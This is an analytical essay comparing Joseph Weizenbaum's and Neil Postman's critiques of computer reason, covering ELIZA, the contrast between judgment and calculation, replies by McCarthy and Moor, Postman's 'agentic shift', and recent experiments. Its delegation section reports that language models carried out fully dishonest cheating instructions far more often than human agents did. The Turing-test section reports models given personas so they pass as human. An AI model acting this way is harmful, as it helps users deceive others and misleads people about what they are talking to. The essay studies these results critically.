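# Neil Postman and Joseph Weizenbaum's shared critique of computer reason

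## Weizenbaum's 1976 argument: deciding is not choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist who became a critic of his field. He grew up in a Jewish family in Berlin, fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen, and helped General Electric automate cheque processing before he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, which argues that people should keep some tasks away from computers, no matter how well computers might perform them.

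Neil Postman (1931–2003) was an American critic of media and education who taught at New York University. His best-known books are *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), on television, and *Technopoly* (1992), on what happens to a culture that takes its authority from technology. He called Weizenbaum's book "great and indispensable" and drew on it in his own work.

### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum's doubts began with ELIZA, a program he wrote and described in print in 1966. It let a person type English sentences to a mainframe computer and get typed English back. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, parodied psychotherapists of Carl Rogers's school, who let the client do most of the talking. Weizenbaum explained that he chose a psychiatric interview because one party is free to "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world", so the program needed no store of facts.

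Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's account of how ELIZA works. The program scans a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Each keyword has rules for splitting the sentence into pieces, and a template turns some of the pieces into a reply. For example, if a user types "It seems that you hate me," a rule for the keyword "you" looks for that word followed later by "me". The program then puts whatever is between them into a stock question and replies, "What makes you think I hate you?"

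Keywords also have ranks. If someone types "I think everybody laughs at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but "everybody" ranks higher, so the program replies "Who in particular are you thinking of?" The reply sounds shrewd because Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind, and he stored that observation in the program as a rank.

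Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA's users became "emotionally involved with the computer" and talked to it in intimate terms. By his account, some asked him to leave the room because the conversation had become too personal. The professional response also troubled him. Angus (1979) recounts in *Wisdom and Machines* that admirers hailed ELIZA as the groundwork for electronic psychotherapy that could reach many more patients than the few available therapists could. Others took it for a general solution to computer understanding of language, although Weizenbaum thought no such solution was possible because everyday talk depends so heavily on context.

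The evidence about users is thin. Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged Badly"), a critical rereading of the book, points out that Weizenbaum never supported his claim that brief contact with ELIZA could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Sarasin also finds Weizenbaum's surprise a little staged, since he had built the program as a deceptive parody. Weizenbaum's 1962 article on how to make a computer appear intelligent lends this some support. It proposed measuring a programmer's success by the share of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled. But the proposal for automated therapy raises a problem even if no user is deluded. A person can know exactly how ELIZA works and still think it fit to treat patients, and Weizenbaum spends most of the book trying to explain what is wrong with that.

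### From "can" to "ought"

Weizenbaum's argument starts with a high estimate of what computers can do. A computer carries out effective procedures, which are sets of rules that fix each next step so completely that a machine can follow them without understanding anything. One general-purpose machine can run any such procedure, given enough time and memory. In the book, Weizenbaum saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle attain, and he thought it wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers will never do certain things.

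Weizenbaum argued that human and computer intelligence differ in kind. People acquire their knowledge by living in a body, among other people, with a history. A computer must acquire its knowledge in some other way, so its intelligence will remain alien to "a certain range of human affairs". Angus says that Weizenbaum stopped looking for a quantitative limit and looked instead for a limit to quantification. Angus observes that you can add apples and oranges once you call them pieces of fruit, but no rule of arithmetic determines whether doing so makes sense in a particular case. Someone has to judge whether what the new label leaves out matters there.

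Weizenbaum took the term "instrumental reason" from the Frankfurt School philosopher Max Horkheimer. It means reasoning about the best means to an end without asking whether the end is good. Weizenbaum accepted such reasoning in its place but objected to its "imperialism", the habit of treating every human problem as a technical one. The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason* highlight one of his stories from the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not feel that moral opposition would be enough, so they proposed replacing the bombing with the widespread use of landmines. The proposal was rational on its own terms. The book also quotes Hannah Arendt's verdict that the makers of American war policy "did not judge; they calculated".

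In his conclusion, on page 227, Weizenbaum concedes that computers *can* make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes even reach "correct" ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He therefore argues that the limits on what computers should do don't depend on their abilities and are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts". Since nobody now has a way to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

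Weizenbaum makes two different claims in that passage. "Always and necessarily" implies a permanent ban, since no future machine could have acceptable grounds for sentencing a prisoner. "Not now", which he says twice, implies a conditional ban that would lapse if somebody found a way to make computers wise. Weizenbaum seems to have wanted the permanent ban, and to justify it he has to rely on the alienness of machine intelligence. The conditional ban is much easier to defend, but progress in engineering could end it.

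In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) reduced the whole book to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into any language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to have computers perform tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan thought the first premise was harder to apply than Weizenbaum supposed, because voting treats people as anonymous units and we want it to. The example shows that treating someone as "less than a whole person" cannot be the entire test. Something else must distinguish voting from automated therapy, and the book does not say what.

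### Deciding and choosing

Summaries of *Computer Power and Human Reason* usually present its central contrast as one between deciding and choosing. The SSRC's entry on the book describes deciding as "a computational activity, something that can ultimately be programmed", and choice as "the product of judgment, not calculation". This wording comes from the summary and is not a quotation from Weizenbaum. Wikipedia has used nearly the same wording.

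Weizenbaum did not always keep to the distinction between deciding and choosing. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage from page 44 of his book as a description of computers. In it, he says that "judgment" is not the proper word for a conclusion reached by logic alone, which would be "nothing more than a determined calculation" with only one possible outcome. This is close to the distinction, although it contrasts judgment with calculation, as the book's subtitle does. On page 227, however, he describes computers as making both decisions and judgments. Ten years later he was stricter, and in a talk excerpted in *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022) he scolded his colleagues for speaking so readily of computer systems that "decide, make judgments, and so on". His vocabulary varied while the idea stayed the same, so the argument should not depend much on the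 dictionary meanings of "decide" and "choose".

Suppose two patients need the same hospital bed. Patient A scores 8 for urgency and 5 for likely benefit from treatment, and patient B scores 6 and 9. A program multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results for each patient, and gives the bed to the patient with the higher total.

| Weight on urgency | Weight on benefit | Patient A | Patient B | Bed goes to |
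|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | B |

If *w* is the weight on urgency and 1 − *w* the weight on benefit, A's total is 5 + 3*w* and B's is 9 − 3*w*, so A wins whenever *w* is above two thirds. Only *w* is open to dispute in this calculation. In the summaries' terms, the program decides, but it can do so only after someone has chosen how much urgency matters against benefit. Wikipedia's article *Joseph Weizenbaum* attributes the general point to him that defining a task and selecting the criteria for completing it are creative acts that rest on human values. Whoever installs the program has therefore made a choice that affects the patients.

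Programs had been learning their own weights since well before 1976. Arthur Samuel's checkers program rated board positions with a weighted sum of features, much like the sum above, and adjusted the weights by playing many games, some against itself, until it beat a champion. No person chose those weights, but the rules of checkers had already settled what counted as winning. A hospital has no such rules, so someone still has to choose the target the weights are fitted to. Suppose its engineers fit them to past records to predict which patients would die within a week without a bed. Urgency might get a weight of 0.8, and A would get the bed by 7.4 to 6.6. If they fit the weights to years of life gained, urgency might get 0.4, and B would get the bed by 7.8 to 6.2.

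The distinction is harder to apply to a third method, in which the engineers fit the weights to the doctors' own past admissions so that the program imitates them. The number then sums up hundreds of human choices, some made in haste or out of prejudice, and no doctor ever endorsed it. One can still say that the engineers chose imitation as the goal, but if choosing includes answering for the result, it is no longer obvious who has chosen. Weizenbaum had already warned in 1972 that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, which leaves a patient who is refused admission nobody to argue with. Learned weights do not refute his argument, but they show that the human choice it relies on can become so remote, and spread across so many people, that it protects nobody.

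*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) takes up a question related to whether a program could come to choose, in a dispute with the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang holds that in some hard choices neither option is better and yet the two are not equal, a relation she calls parity. The paper considers an algorithm that picks between arriving earlier with a 0.5 chance of killing a pedestrian and arriving later with everyone safe. It argues that picking correctly would not make the algorithm responsive to reasons, because such responsiveness is not a behavioural property that one can train or code. Weizenbaum would have agreed, but the paper draws a different lesson. It argues that since no AI responds to reasons, judging AIs by a standard defined in terms of reasons is unproductive, and it is better to begin with how they handle any choice at all.

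Angus, a sympathetic reviewer, identified the weakest point in the contrast between calculation and judgment. Weizenbaum describes calculation and its defects at length but leaves the reader wondering what judgment is. Angus warned that unless judgment has some content of its own, reason stays with the technicians and their critics are left with "an empty faith in an undefined other". The hospital bed example gives judgment a little of that content. There, judgment means settling how far one good outweighs another when no common measure is given, and being ready to defend the answer. This describes a role and its duties, but it does not show that a machine could never fill the role, which is what "always and necessarily" requires.

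### McCarthy's "unreasonable book"

John McCarthy, who headed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and had named the field, reviewed the book in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum (1976) replied that April in *A Response to John McCarthy*, which lists five "main points" that McCarthy had found in the book and accepts only one without complaint, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. He denied having written that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans, and cited his own page 210. He also denied having said that science leads people to a wrong view of life. He claimed that science, or any other system of thought, impoverishes the world when people take it for the only legitimate perspective. He answered the charge that he thought certain people and institutions bad by saying that he knew of very few bad people, but that the Department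 of Defense was on the whole bad.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum's most useful disagreement concerns therapy. McCarthy had observed that tasks which should not be done at all should not be done by computers either. Weizenbaum agreed, and Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls that he later offered this rule to his profession as a moral minimum. The rule doesn't settle whether computers should practise psychotherapy, since both men thought people sometimes should. McCarthy saw no remaining objection if a machine could cure patients. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He argued that surgeons who spend years looking at patients as things to cut and sew may come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that therapy by machine "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image" in the patient, and that the resulting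 picture of what a human being is would do the culture too much harm.

This is a better argument than the one from alien intelligence because Weizenbaum names a harm. But the argument relies heavily on the word "necessarily", and Weizenbaum offered no evidence for his prediction about patients beyond the analogy with surgeons.

McCarthy had challenged Weizenbaum to show a way to knowledge besides science. Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew that his children were biologically his own, and how many of the important actions of his life he had based on anything he had scientifically validated. Much of the rest of the exchange is bad-tempered on both sides. McCarthy traced the book to "new left" politics, and Weizenbaum compared that to calling someone a "commie". Neither gave way, and in a message that September, Weizenbaum (1976) noted that McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify his review, or,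 as he preferred to say, to "correct" it.

Buchanan also charged Weizenbaum with unreason, but more calmly. Weizenbaum asks why a refusal to do dangerous research should need explaining, and elsewhere urges scientists to say no when an inner voice tells them that an act is wrong. Buchanan replied that other people cannot hear that voice, and do not necessarily feel safer for knowing that a scientist has consulted it. This objection succeeds by Weizenbaum's own standard. He complained that nobody can challenge a machine's output, but a scientist who appeals to conscience without giving reasons is no easier to challenge.

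### Moor: a question of competence

The philosopher James Moor made the most systematic reply. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) first argues that computers do make decisions. In a narrow sense, deciding is just arriving at a course of action, as a coin toss does. In a broad sense, it includes investigating and evaluating the alternatives, which Samuel's checkers program also did. How well a computer decides is then an empirical question, to be settled case by case. A track record is enough when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but when they are fuzzy, as in grading essays, one also looks at the justifications. Moor's example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules and could explain how it had used them, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in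 75% of cases.

Moor makes two points against Weizenbaum. First, an outsider to human life may lack information, but that is different from lacking competence, and the information can be supplied. A computer that never has an infection may still be very good at treating one. Second, the "bases" that no one should accept are ambiguous. If Weizenbaum meant the machine's internal workings, we routinely trust other people without knowing theirs. If he meant the reasons it gives, a computer might conceivably offer excellent ones, even "a superb philosophical theory of justice". On either reading, Weizenbaum had not shown that the bases must always be unacceptable. This seems right as an objection to the permanent ban. It doesn't answer the objection about patients' self-image, but Moor also wants to examine the consequences of using a computer, so Weizenbaum's fear would become something to investigate.

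Moor was wary of handing decisions to computers. He wrote that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Since a computer is not morally or legally responsible for anything, he argued, people must keep asking what it is competent to do and why it should do it. But he rejected the rule that humans should always be able to override a computer. If computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people intervened, it could be right to prevent people from intervening.

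Moor's general advice is to regard computer decision making "instrumentally", as a means to our goals, which is the habit of mind Weizenbaum attacked. But this view leads Moor to set a limit too. He concludes that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. We judge every other decision by these norms, and we have no further standard that could show a computer had got them right.

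Moor thought this ban would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic values, but the hospital bed example makes that doubtful. If everyone agrees that the aim is to save the most years of life, the weight on urgency is an empirical matter, and a program may well estimate it better than a committee. But if people disagree about whether the sickest should come first even when they stand to gain less, the same weight sets a priority among basic values, and by Moor's rule no computer should set it. Because the number looks the same in both cases, someone has to recognise before the program runs whether it is an empirical estimate or a value judgment, and Moor's test of competence cannot distinguish the two.

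## What Postman took from Weizenbaum, 1990 to 1992

On 11 October 1990 Postman spoke in Stuttgart to the German Informatics Society, at a meeting sponsored by IBM-Germany. He told the computer scientists that he knew little more about their machines than the average person did, and that he had found the descriptions of their talks mysterious. But he claimed to know what technologies undo in a culture, a subject he thought computer experts knew very little about. In *Informing Ourselves to Death*, Postman (1990) said that apart from Weizenbaum he had never heard anyone "speak seriously and comprehensively about the disadvantages of computer technology", and he wondered whether the profession was hiding something.

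Postman does not mention Weizenbaum again in the speech, which is mostly about information. He argued that information was useful while it was scarce, because people sought it out to solve particular problems. Printing ended the scarcity, and by 1990 Americans had 11,520 newspapers, 260,000 billboards and some 40,000 new book titles a year. He thought they had also lost any shared picture of the world that would let them tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. As evidence he described a trick he played on colleagues who had not yet read the morning's *New York Times*. He would tell them about a study in which people lost weight by eating chocolate eclairs six times a day, and most of them believed him, or at least did not disbelieve him. He compared their situation to turning over cards from a shuffled pack, where no card can surprise them.

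Postman said that computers only add to the supply of information. He asked his audience whether a lack of information had caused Iraq to invade Kuwait that summer, and whether it caused children to starve in Ethiopia or couples to divorce. He thought the answer was plainly no, and concluded that what makes people most miserable "has nothing to do with the sort of information made accessible by computers".

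His examples don't fully support that conclusion. Knowledge might help to solve a problem even if ignorance did not cause it. When war causes a famine, for example, relief workers still need to know which districts have run out of grain. Yet Postman (1992) repeated the argument in *Technopoly* and called the computer "useless" for addressing such problems. His passing remark in Stuttgart that the computer "cannot tell us what questions are worth asking" is easier to defend, and it is close to Weizenbaum's view that people draw on their values when they define a task.

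The complaint about quantity is Postman's own and continues what he had written about the telegraph in *Amusing Ourselves to Death*. Weizenbaum did not even accept that computers produce information. In a debate with him printed in Der Spiegel (1987), Klaus Haefner, a computer scientist in Bremen who welcomed the computerisation of daily life, described the computer as a system that produces new information from old. Weizenbaum objected that it produces information only in the sense that a power station produces energy, by transforming what goes in. If a machine solves a huge equation and prints the number 17, the number is information only to someone who can relate it to the problem. On this view, the flood that worried Postman consists of symbols, and people lack an interpretation of them.

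Elon University's database of predictions files the speech under "Information Overload," which is a fair label. Postman said it would be "fatuous" of him to warn against every conceivable use of a computer, and he did not name any tasks that people should withhold from computers, whereas Weizenbaum's book is about such tasks.

### The borrowings in *Technopoly*

The book that followed is about more than computers. Postman sorts cultures into three kinds. In a tool-using culture, people's beliefs govern what they do with their tools. In a technocracy, such as nineteenth-century America, technology and tradition compete, and both survive. In a Technopoly, tradition has become invisible, and the culture looks to technology for authority and satisfaction and "takes its orders from technology". Postman also calls this "totalitarian technocracy", and in 1992 he thought the United States was the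 only example.

Postman also defines Technopoly as what happens when a society's defences against information break down, which links the idea to the Stuttgart speech. He means institutions that tell people what to ignore, as a court does when it excludes hearsay, or a university when it offers no courses in astrology. When these defences weaken, people turn to bureaucracies, experts and standardised tests to manage the information, and these generate more of it.

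Weizenbaum has no part in this general theory. Postman names Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul, Herbert Read, Arnold Gehlen and Ivan Illich as earlier authors who argued the case against technology. He first mentions Weizenbaum on page 107, at the start of the chapter on computers, where he praises Weizenbaum's "great and indispensable book" on the ideas embedded in computer technology. But he adds that Weizenbaum ran into difficulties, "as everyone else has", because computers are universal. A stethoscope has one use in one setting, so a critic can say what habits of mind it encourages. People use computers to design water slides, search the Bible and pick investments, and they also build them into other machines, so it is hard to isolate any idea that computers as such promote.

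The computer's universality led Weizenbaum to ask which tasks people should withhold from it. On page 110, Postman gives this question one clause, "the assumption that whatever a computer can do, it should do", in a list of issues Weizenbaum raised. The list also includes Weizenbaum's doubts about research in artificial intelligence and his concern with how computers change the way people see the world. Postman then takes up this last concern, which he calls the ideology of the computer, and does not return to the argument about what computers ought to do.

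On page 116 Postman quotes Weizenbaum at some length for the first time. Weizenbaum wrote that people had announced a computer revolution many times, but that if one measures a revolution by the social change it brings, "then there has been no computer revolution". Postman uses this to support his claim that when a university or a court automates its operations, it becomes more imposing and perhaps more efficient, but any defects in its assumptions remain, and people stop asking whether they need the operation at all. He calls the computer the talcum powder of the mind, in contrast to the printing press, which David Riesman had called "the gunpowder of the mind".

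The quotation fits awkwardly with the rest of the chapter, where Postman says that computers have led people to think of themselves as machines and to lose faith in their own judgment, which would be a very large social change. He can hold both views only if "revolution" means a change in institutions, which computers have propped up, rather than in how people see themselves.

Postman does not go as far as Weizenbaum in saying that computers are merely ingenious devices for unimportant functions, or that the computer revolution is "an explosion of nonsense". He writes that this judgment might need amending, because the computer is "a technology of a thousand uses". The possibilities he had in mind included virtual reality, about which he was sardonic, and electronic writing, which he thought might create new literary forms as printing had. His endnotes cite a page of Weizenbaum's book for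 the remark about revolution but give no source for "explosion of nonsense". An amateur English translation of the debate in Der Spiegel gives the headline as "It is an explosion of nonsense", so Postman may have taken the phrase from there, directly or at second hand.

The last borrowing, on page 131, comes in an attack on intelligence tests and has little to do with computers. Postman draws on Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*. Gould's first objection is that testers turn an abstract word, "intelligence", into a thing. They then rank everyone by it in a single series, and forget that somebody had to define it in a particular way, so the number looks objective. Postman sums up with Weizenbaum's claim that the idea that one can measure intelligence "along a single linear scale" has caused "untold harm", especially in education.

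This borrowing comes closest of the three to the central argument of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Like the totals in the hospital bed example, an IQ score puts different things on a single scale and hides the choices made in doing so. Postman has what he needs here to make Weizenbaum's point about human choice, but he directs his criticism at psychologists and pollsters.

### Judgment, calculation and polls

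Postman does not use the distinction between deciding and choosing on any of the pages where he names Weizenbaum. The nearest parallel is on page 118, where he describes "a loss of confidence in human judgment and subjectivity". He writes that people have devalued their capacity "to see things whole" and put their faith in "technical calculation". Judgment and calculation are the two terms in the subtitle of Weizenbaum's book, but Postman does not cite him for them. He had already used the pair on page 51, where he traces it to Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management. One assumption he finds in Taylor's 1911 book is that "technical calculation is in all respects superior to human judgment". Postman may also have had Weizenbaum in mind, but nothing in the text indicates it.

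Postman does use the word "deciding" in an important place, but he means nearly the opposite of what it means in the usual summaries of Weizenbaum, where deciding is the part that a machine can do. In the spring of 1990 Postman attended a retreat at which 23 Democratic congressmen discussed the future of America. Eight of their ten consultants were pollsters, and he watched the politicians' own ideas recede as the pollsters reported the trends. He complains that polling puts leaders under pressure "to forgo deciding anything for themselves". Here deciding is a human act that requires experience and makes a person answerable.

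Polls also fit Weizenbaum's contrast imperfectly, because a politician who defers to a poll is deferring to other people's opinions. Postman replies that the poll has changed what an opinion is. It records a yes or no to a question the pollster wrote, often from people who know nothing about the subject, and leaves out the discussion that might have changed their minds. This makes a poll rather like the program that imitates doctors' past admissions decisions, since nobody has to take responsibility for the result.

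### The agentic shift

Postman's most original contribution to the subject is his account of how people escape responsibility. He borrowed the term "agentic shift" from Stanley Milgram, the psychologist who studied obedience, and uses it for the process by which people transfer responsibility for an outcome "from themselves to a more abstract agent". With computers, he thinks, the shift begins when "We use the computer to calculate" becomes "The computer calculates", because a computer that calculates might also decide not to. So when a bank teller tells a customer that an account balance is unavailable because "the computers are down", the teller implies that nobody at the bank is responsible.

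Appeals to a computer's authority work only if the listener accepts them. Postman, who ran a university department, was amazed at how obediently people accepted explanations that began "The computer shows" or "The computer has determined". He compared these phrases to "It is God's will". He admitted that he had occasionally used them himself when pressed, and that nobody had ever answered "Garbage in, garbage out". He thought bureaucrats naturally welcomed a machine that made decisions seem beyond their control.

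Weizenbaum had complained about both the loss of responsibility and the talk of computers deciding things. Postman explains that such talk is attractive because it protects the speaker. The habit is hard to avoid, even for Postman. A few pages after warning against language that gives a computer a will, he writes that "the computer argues" for technical solutions to our most serious problems.

Postman's darkest example is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Postman says we cannot dismiss the possibility that Eichmann would never have had to answer for his actions if he could have blamed "a battery of computers". The example is weak because Eichmann did offer a similar excuse. As Postman reports earlier in the book, Eichmann said he had no part in Nazi theory and dealt only with the technical problem of moving people. The court in Jerusalem convicted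 him anyway. Postman would need a reason to think that judges would be more willing to excuse someone who blamed a computer than someone who blamed a chain of command.

He also makes a claim that researchers can test more directly. After the shift, he writes, people may pursue "ill-advised or even inhuman goals" without much remorse, because the computer can accomplish them. If he is right, people should behave worse when they can delegate the act to a machine.

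### Delegation in the laboratory

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published thirteen studies of this kind in *Nature* in 2025, with more than 8,000 participants. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the main task. Participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported it themselves, and others delegated the report to a machine. The delegators instructed the machine by writing a rule for each possible roll, by choosing an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player whose records would train it, or by setting a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

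| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through rules they wrote | about 75% |
| Through training data they chose | about half |
| Through a goal they set | 12–16% |

The results support Postman's prediction about behaviour, but they also suggest that the presence of a computer is only part of the explanation. About a quarter of people were willing to be dishonest when they had to write the lie out as a rule, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", compared with a twentieth of those who reported in person. Honesty fell furthest when participants could leave the lie unstated and only express a preference, by moving a dial towards profit. Some of them may not have thought of this as an instruction to lie.

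The goal-setting result is also a problem for Weizenbaum. Participants in that condition chose the goal and left the means to the machine, as the contrast between choosing and deciding seems to recommend, but they were less honest than participants in any other condition. Letting people choose the goals is evidently not enough to make them take responsibility for the results.

The experiments leave much of the agentic shift untested. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports what participants did but gives no measure of how responsible they felt. Rahwan's explanation, that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions", is an interpretation of the results. The figures also do not show whether anyone else would accept "the computer did it" as an excuse, as people do at Postman's bank. The effect may also come from delegation in general. When participants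 wrote instructions in their own words for either a language model or a human agent, the researchers found only "some evidence" of more dishonest intentions towards the model.

Postman might not have accepted the studies as evidence. Although he borrowed Milgram's term, he denied that Milgram's experiments were science. About 65% of Milgram's subjects obeyed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, but Postman objected that this showed only how people behaved in a laboratory under Milgram's conditions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development has a partial answer for the die-roll task, since earlier research had linked behaviour in it to dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as fare dodging, though that is still very different from conduct in a government office.

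Postman emphasised the other 35%, who refused. The delegation studies also tested refusal, by asking people and language models to carry out other participants' instructions. Both complied with honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instructions were fully dishonest, human agents complied in 42% of cases in the die-roll task and GPT-4 in 93%. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The researchers found the same pattern in other models of the period, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, though newer models may behave differently. The agentic shift concerns who takes the blame after an act, but these results suggest that an organisation that replaces a clerk with a machine may also remove the person who would have refused to carry it out. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was a line in the user's own prompt that explicitly forbade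 cheating, but this is of little use when the user wants to cheat.

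## Their doubts about thinking machines, and where they differ

People find it easier to blame a computer for a decision if they half believe it has a mind. In *Technopoly*, before he discusses the agentic shift, Postman argues that no computer has a mind or ever could.

1. Humans are like machines in some respects. Postman grants this.
2. Enthusiasts for artificial intelligence move from there to the claim that humans are little else but machines, then that they are machines, and finally that machines are human beings. Postman calls this "metaphor gone mad".
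3. The slide depends on redefining words for mental states. McCarthy said that even a thermostat can have beliefs. When the philosopher John Searle asked him what his own thermostat believed, he listed three beliefs: that it was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. On this usage, a belief is only something that a person or a device does.
4. But to simulate a mental state is not to duplicate it, a distinction that Searle had made well known.
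5. Meaning is what makes a mind, and it includes feelings, experiences and sensations that people sometimes cannot put into symbols.
6. A computer has only symbols. Without them, Postman says, it is "merely a pile of junk".
7. A computer therefore cannot understand anything, and research in artificial intelligence will never produce a creature that does.

Inferring "machines are human beings" from "humans are like machines" is a fallacy, but exposing it proves less than Postman suggests. People can reach a true belief by bad reasoning, so humans might still be machines of some kind. McCarthy also claimed less than Postman implies. He said that a thermostat has beliefs, but he did not call it a human being.

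The difference between simulating something and duplicating it matters more, but it doesn't apply to everything. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, whereas a program that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Postman's case depends on understanding being like the storm, so that simulating it doesn't produce it. He reaches this conclusion by including feelings in his definition of meaning, and by asserting as a "plain fact" that human mental life is rooted in biology and that no machine can duplicate it. He doesn't argue for this claim in these pages.

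The definition also suits some subjects better than others. Postman says that ELIZA can ask "Why are you worried about your mother?" without knowing what the question means "or even that the question means". Perhaps nobody can fully understand that question without having worried about someone, but a person hardly needs a particular feeling to understand that 17 is a prime number.

Postman cites Weizenbaum for support here, writing that human intelligence, "as Weizenbaum has tried energetically to remind everyone, is not transferable". He gives no page reference, and the phrase captures only half of Weizenbaum's view. Weizenbaum did think that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, but he set no limit on how far it might grow.

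The two men were closer in their fear of what comparing humans to machines does to people. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes Weizenbaum as insisting that "ultimately a line dividing human and machine intelligence must be drawn". Without one, he wrote, the advocates of computerised psychotherapy might be heralds of an age that regards man as "nothing but clock-work". He thought computers had only strengthened older pressures to see people as machines. Postman agreed that the metaphor was older than the computer, and saw it in doctors who treat the body as a set of replaceable parts and in factories that treat workers the same way.

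As evidence that the metaphor had spread, Postman cites people who speak of "programming" themselves. He also cites newspaper coverage of a rogue program that clogged some six thousand computers in November 1988. The newspapers called the program a virus, wrote that it had "infected" machines, and reported hopes of a "vaccine". Postman thinks this language reflects "a profound shift in perception". That is a lot to infer from vocabulary, since people can use a metaphor without taking it literally, as economists do when they speak of financial contagion.

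### What ELIZA did not prove

Postman's account of ELIZA on page 110 is unreliable. He writes that ELIZA "showed how easy it was to meet Turing's test for intelligence", that Weizenbaum had "in effect, created a Turing machine", and that Weizenbaum eventually pulled the program off the computer network.

The Turing machine and the Turing test are both named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, and Postman conflates them under the date 1936. In that year Turing described the Turing machine, an imaginary machine that could carry out any computation that rules can specify. He used it to prove that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. He proposed the test in 1950. In his original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man who pretends to be a woman and with a woman who tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator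 would be wrong as often when a computer took the man's part.

Every general-purpose computer, including the IBM 7094 that ran ELIZA, is a Turing machine apart from its limited memory. Postman evidently used the term to mean a machine that passes Turing's test, but ELIZA's users were not conducting that test, because they talked to one partner and had no human to compare it with. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, says that the test had little to do with ELIZA as Weizenbaum conceived it. He says Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret each other, and that ELIZA came to look like an attempt to build a conversational machine only because it later became famous.

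Postman's evidence is that some users "refused to believe that they were conversing with a mere machine". But the user Weizenbaum mentioned most often, his secretary, knew that the program understood nothing and still reacted as if he had interrupted a private conversation. People can confide in a machine without mistaking it for a person. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, concludes more carefully from ELIZA that passing Turing's test requires only "the ability to simulate conversation".

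Weizenbaum thought that people also simulate understanding. In an interview that Shrager quotes, he said that people at cocktail parties often reply suitably to remarks they have not really understood, and he added, "It's not cheating." This makes it harder to separate utterance from meaning as sharply as Postman does, since people often say things without meaning much by them.

The story of the withdrawal is doubtful, and Postman cites no source for it. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* explains that computer time was so valuable that ELIZA could run only on a time-sharing system, which users reached remotely. If Postman's "network" was that system, Weizenbaum could have removed his program from it. If Postman meant the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, Weizenbaum had nothing to remove, because his own version was never accessible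 there. According to *The Accidental AI*, which reprints a later part of Shrager's history, the version that spread on the ARPANET was a copy that Bernie Cosell wrote in another programming language from Weizenbaum's published description. People soon forgot Weizenbaum's version. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they found a printout of it in his MIT archives and got it running again.

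### ELIZA against the language models

Researchers have since given ELIZA the Turing test, which Postman thought it had passed. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had interrogators chat with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. The 284 participants were students in San Diego and workers recruited online. The researchers tested ELIZA alongside large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of writing. They gave some of these models the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In a second experiment, with 205 new participants, every conversation lasted fifteen minutes.

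A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win about half the time, because the interrogators would be guessing.

| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
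| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

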